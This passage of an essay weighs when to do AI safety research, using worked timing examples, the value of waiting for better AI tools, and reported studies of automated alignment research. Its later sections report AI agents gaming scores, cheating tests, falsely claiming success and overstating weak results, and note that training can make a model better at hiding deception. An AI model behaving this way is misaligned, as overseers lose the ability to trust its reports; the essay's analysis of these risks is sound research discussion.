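The student can take a research job and produce the equivalent of 0.5 years of useful work annually for four years, then 1 year annually after that. A doctorate over the same four years would yield 0.2 years of useful work annually, then 1.5 annually once it is finished. The doctorate leads to more total output than the job from about 6.4 years after the start.

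The engineer already has the skills the student wants to acquire, so has little reason to delay moving into safety work under either date. The engineer can either do only research or spend a fifth of the time training newcomers. Suppose a full year of training others leads to three extra years of work, all of it five years later. Training then adds nothing by 2029, but by 2046 it adds 9 years of work and takes 4 years away from the engineer's own research.

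Nearsightedness gives the theorist a reason to wait, while serial depth gives a reason to start early. Work on present-day systems is worth 0.7 a year. The theory project takes ten years of sequential steps and is worth 60 if it fits the AI systems that people build, but nothing if it is unfinished. A project chosen in 2026 has a one in five chance of fitting. By 2036, the theorist will know more and can choose a project with a one in three chance of fitting. If AI is certain to arrive in 2046, the theorist therefore does best to study present-day systems for ten years before starting the theory project.

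But that plan leaves no margin for error. If AI arrives in 2041, a theorist who started in 2026 will have contributed 15.5, while one who waited until 2036 will have contributed 7. Serial depth sets a latest safe starting date, and someone who doesn't know the deadline should start well before that date. A theorist might also postpone some steps because AI systems may soon be able to do them.

The donor has enough money to pay one researcher for a year. If the donor invests it at 5% for 15 years, it would pay for about two years of research, assuming salaries haven't risen. If the donor spends it on training, there is a one in three chance of bringing in someone who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, and who works for ten years after a year of preparation. Over 20 years, training is better than saving, and saving is better than paying for research now. If only three years are left,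 the donor should pay for research that can start at once.

None of the four knows which date is right. If a year of work counts the same in both cases, the student should choose the doctorate unless the chance of AI in three years is above 88%. But the field will have done much less work by 2029 than by 2046, so an extra year of work will matter more if AI arrives in 2029. If we use Cotton-Barratt's median figure of ten times as much work in the later case, and assume logarithmic returns as he does, the threshold falls to 43%. Similar calculations give thresholds of 45% for the engineer's day of training and 41% for the donor's choice between training and research.

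Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 63% chance of AI before early 2033, when the doctorate would still have contributed less than the research job. A student who shares that forecast should probably take the job, since an hour of work also counts for more if AI comes early. Ord puts the chance of AI within five years at about one in five, and a student who agrees with him should probably do the doctorate.

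## Waiting for AI systems to do the safety research

The inductive argument also has a short-range version based on improving tools. AI systems get better at writing code and running experiments every few months, so a safety project that would take a researcher most of this year might take a few weeks of their time next year. The researcher could write the idea down now, work on something else, and hand the plan to an AI system later. This version doesn't depend on anyone understanding AI risk better in the future. It can also appeal to people who expect powerful AI soon, because the progress that makes them want to hurry means each project will take less of a researcher's time later.

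### Faster spaceships

If engineers launched a probe towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 and kept improving their engines, a probe they launched in 2040 could overtake it. Similarly, a company that began a training run of several years in 2022 would probably have ended up with a language model no better than that of a company that began a much shorter run in 2024.

Researchers can switch to better tools halfway through a project, whereas nobody can replace a space probe's engine in flight. Suppose a project needs four years of work at today's speed, and new tools double a researcher's speed at the end of each year. Someone who starts now and never changes tools finishes in four years. Someone who waits two years before starting works four times as fast and finishes three years from now. But someone who starts now and adopts each new tool does one year's worth of work in the first year, two in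 the second, and the last in three months, finishing in two and a quarter years.

So waiting reduces the labour needed, in this case from two and a quarter years to one, but it doesn't usually produce the result sooner. It can be faster if early work goes out of date. For example, a researcher who spends a year measuring how well current chatbots resist manipulation may have to repeat the measurements once companies replace those chatbots.

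If the time needed for coding halves every year, a project that takes a year of coding today will take three months if it starts two years from now. A researcher should then have a particular reason to start now. One good reason is to find and report a security flaw before an attacker finds it. Another is that other researchers are waiting for the result and would save time by having it sooner. The project may also teach the researcher lasting skills or draw other people to the problem.

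### A 12-month project

Suppose a project would take one researcher 12 months today, but tools that arrive in a year will cut it to three. Someone who starts now finishes in month 12, and someone who waits a year finishes in month 15. The table shows what happens if people need the result by month 10, 18 or 30.

| Result needed by | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | Too late | Too late |
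| Month 18 | Done, with 6 months for other work | Done, with 15 months for other work |
| Month 30 | Done, with 18 months for other work | Done, with 27 months for other work |

If the deadline is month 10, better tools come too late. The researcher has to start immediately on a smaller version of the project, or find a colleague to share the work.

For the two later deadlines, waiting shortens the project by nine months, but this helps only if the tools speed up the project more than the researcher's other work. Suppose they make both four times as fast. By month 18, a researcher who starts the project now has had six months for other work, all with the new tools, which is worth 24 months at the old speed. One who waits has had 12 months at the old speed and three with the new tools, which is also worth 24. Someone who would spend the year teaching, advising officials or working out what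 to measure probably gains from postponing a large programming job, but postponing it to do a different programming job gains nothing.

The three-month figure also depends on programming and experiments making up most of the project. If they take 80% of the time and tools make them 16 times as fast, the 12 months shrink to three. If they take only half of the time, the project still takes about 6.4 months with the same tools, and the researcher who waits finishes just after month 18. Estimating how much of a project consists of judgement, discussion and checking can therefore help a researcher decide whether to postpone it.

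With a deadline of month 30, the researcher could wait longer. If the tools become four times as fast again by month 24, the project will take about three weeks. But the second year of waiting saves only a little over two months of labour, compared with nine for the first, and leaves much less time to recover if the tools are worse than expected.

### Work that can't be left to the end

Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, uses "endgame" for the time just before, or even after, people start running AI systems that could get irreversibly out of control. He agrees that some safety work has to happen then, such as checking a system's code for faults, which nobody can do before the code exists. But he objects to moving people from today's research to endgame work just because they will know more about the systems by then.

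One of Byrnes's reasons is that safety researchers in the endgame will be in a great hurry, because if they don't release their system soon, somebody less careful probably will release one. They can't make up for this simply by hiring, because few of the people available will already know the subject, and some of the work, such as sorting out basic concepts and persuading other scientists, has steps that must be done in order. Byrnes points out that some prominent AI researchers had read the main arguments about AI risk and still rejected them.

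Early findings can also influence which kind of AI people build. Once one approach is close to success, a safer approach that is years behind has little chance of catching up. Researchers might also recognise a fault without knowing how to correct it. They might see that a system deceives them, train it until they no longer catch it, and end up with a system that is better at hiding its deception. They might even find that they need a different design when there is no time to start again.

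Byrnes also rejects hurrying towards the endgame so that the most useful research can begin. He compares this to having every safety researcher hibernate for some years, which is obviously worse than having them work through those years. A commenter gave a different reason an early endgame might be better. If three companies have the most capable models and one of them concentrates on safety, perhaps a third of automated research will be about safety. If five less careful companies catch up in the next two years, the share could fall to an eighth.

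Byrnes accepts that the endgame may already have begun, though he didn't think so when he wrote. He favours doing some work now and planning the rest for later, which is compatible with postponing a programming job for a year. Some of his examples of useful early work may now be good candidates for delay. They include a list of 200 projects in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and many such projects involve a lot of programming. His case for working now is much stronger for forming concepts and persuading people, since faster coding does little to speed up either.

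### Adding or multiplying

How much today's research matters also depends on how human work will combine with AI work later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple possibilities. Let H stand for the human contribution and A for the AI contribution. In the additive model, people and AI systems each do part of a fixed amount of work:

total research = H + A

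In the multiplicative model, people increasingly act as research managers, and what the AI systems achieve depends on how well people direct and judge them:

total research = H × A

Suppose H is 10 and A grows to 1,000. Raising H to 11 increases the additive total from 1,010 to 1,011, about 0.1%, and the multiplicative total from 10,000 to 11,000, or 10%. So if the additive model is right, most of today's human research will hardly matter once AI systems do safety research on a large scale. Under the multiplicative model, whatever people learn now makes all of that later research more productive.

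In a narrower version, AI systems can speed up only the lines of research that people have already started. H is then the number of promising lines, and a researcher who starts a new one does much more good than someone who adds an experiment to an existing one.

Neither version is a reason to do every project now. In the multiplicative model, a project done now matters later to the extent that it improves people's understanding or gives AI systems something new to work on. Six months of writing routine code may do little of either.

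A commenter on the post doubted that expert supervision would be the main limit for long. The commenter thought the greater difficulty might be that nobody could safely use the most capable systems, in which case developing ways to monitor them and check their work would help more. The commenter recommended working now on problems people must solve before they can safely use AI for research, and on subjects that AI will be slow to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions. A few years of human work might make some other problems suitable for AI systems. The post's author replied that people have no scientific way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so they need to make progress on the basic research before they can say that a monitoring method has made a system safe enough to use.

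Another reader could get useful answers from language models only on subjects they almost understood already, because several convincing wrong answers usually came first. For someone who can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones, H might even be negative, with more AI work producing more mistakes.

### What AI researchers have managed so far

AI systems already do some kinds of safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes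 on one graphics processor, and shared their results.

Each method's score combined results from three to five public tests. A method had to improve the model's results on all of them, and a separate check disqualified it if the model became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

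For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, an agent cost only about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150.

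One part of the experiment is directly relevant to the multiplicative model. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with an idea from one of the human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so for these problems people added little by suggesting what to try first.

But the agents still depended on earlier human work. Of their methods for reducing agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% used the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, though this compares only two runs. People had also defined the ten faults and built the tests for them. The experiment counts against the idea that agents need an expert to choose each method, but it fits the narrower version of the model,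 in which AI speeds up lines of research that people have already started.

In a further trial, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is close to what people hope for when they plan to have each generation of AI make the next one safe. But the audit covered only those ten faults, and the agents would have no test to work on for a new kind of fault. Anthropic's post announcing the results, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), has a broader title than the paper, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

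The same model did much worse on questions that had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about controlling the character traits of language models, and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

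The agents did all of the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, nine out of 11 of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with reasonable ideas, dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests, and presented the negative results as important findings. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both agents had AI reviewers that pointed out many of the faults people later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims and never fundamentally changed their approach, although each finished with more than half of its budget for model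 use left.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems, so the problems probably aren't peculiar to one model. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

It isn't clear that AI systems' judgement improves as fast as their engineering. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures "research taste" in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that scores fall over time once a shortcut is removed, and that some end up below chance. He suggests that the models and the people who wrote the answers may simply disagree about what good research is. Even so, the results give some reason to worry about leaving the choice of research questions to AI.

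OpenAI's internal reports also suggest that AI systems are better at engineering than at judgement. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

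For the 12-month project, all this suggests doing the thinking now and the programming later. A researcher could spend a month or two of this year deciding what to measure and what result would change their mind, then leave most of the experiments for better tools to run. If the project produces a good test for a fault that nobody can yet measure, agents like those of Chen and colleagues could start working on that fault immediately.

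### Checking the results

Researchers who delegate work to AI agents may spend the time they save checking the results. If checking one agent's daily work takes an hour, a researcher with an eight-hour day can supervise at most eight agents and will have no time for anything else. Doubling the number of agents would then double the number of results without increasing how many get checked.

The results of some tasks are easy to check. A program can confirm a proof written in a formal language, and a score on a good test can show that a fault has become rarer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such tasks "crisp" and contrast them with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is judging whether a model that behaves well in tests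 will also behave well when it has the power to cause a disaster, since nobody can safely give it that power to find out.

The argument applies even if the AI systems doing the research don't want to deceive anyone. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain after training are the ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people don't expect. For instance, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Future solutions might also rest on arguments that no person can follow.

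Another danger is that AI systems doing safety research may make the same mistake in several tests. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000. If the same AI system built one mistaken assumption into all three, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. People share assumptions too, but AI systems with the same training may share more of them, and they can produce so much evidence that it is hard to see which results depend on the same assumption.

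In most sciences, later work gradually exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in AI the correction may come too late, because a company could release a dangerous system based on a mistaken safety assessment. They consider such a mistake worse in one respect than failing to find a solution, because a team that fails to find one knows that it has failed.

There is already some evidence of cheating on measurable tasks. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a method they reported. That is only 2.4%, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the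 time. Work on checking AI research is therefore a poor candidate for delay, because people need it before they can rely on AI systems to do safety research.

### If the helpers arrive with the danger

An AI system that can do months of safety research can probably also do months of research on making AI more capable. Suppose such systems make safety research five times as fast and capabilities research 20 times as fast. Two years' worth of capabilities progress would then take about five weeks, during which safety researchers would do about six months' worth of work. They would have done less by the time the next dangerous system arrived than if neither field had sped up.

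AI systems may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Agents do best when they have a clear score to improve, and it is often easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help to solve alignment, but says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Faster research may begin sooner at Anthropic, which warns in its share-listing documents, quoted in Zvi's *AI #193*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

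The extra work needed to make a system safe, sometimes called a safety tax, also changes as AI becomes more capable. It may be fairly low for systems about as capable as a person, which would find it hard to gain much power while companies were watching for it. It may be highest for somewhat more capable systems, which could do far more damage while researchers were still learning how to control them. Later it may fall again as general safety methods become available. If this is right, people have to make the first human-level systems safe themselves, but could then use them to prepare for the most dangerous period. The pattern is a guess, though, and the preparation might have to happen very quickly.

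A slower pace of development would leave more time for safety research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has done the same in two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Zvi's *AI #197* describes the second essay.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models safety progress as moderate until people can build the decisive system, because until then researchers can study only earlier ones. Once people can build it but haven't yet released it, he expects a "safety windfall". Progress is very fast for some weeks or months, since researchers can experiment on the system itself and perhaps use it to help. It stays fast for about another year, returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years, and then becomes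 very slow as only the hardest problems remain.

Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years before releasing the system. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is to develop the system sooner so that the windfall comes earlier. This resembles the hurry Byrnes objects to, but Bostrom's model favours it partly because he counts only the interests of people alive now, many of whom will die of age or disease if advanced AI comes too late to help them. He notes that someone who also counts future generations could favour very long delays. The model can't show that a windfall will happen, because its rates of progress are also assumptions.

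The model helps show when early work matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and that safety work done before the system exists would halve it. If the company releases the system at once, the risk is 10% with the early work and 20% without it. If the company first pauses, and research during the pause cuts the remaining risk by three quarters, the risk is 2.5% with the early work and 5% without it. The early work therefore lowers the final risk by ten percentage points without a pause but only 2.5 with one. A researcher who expects companies to release such systems without a long pause has much less reason to leave safety work for the windfall.
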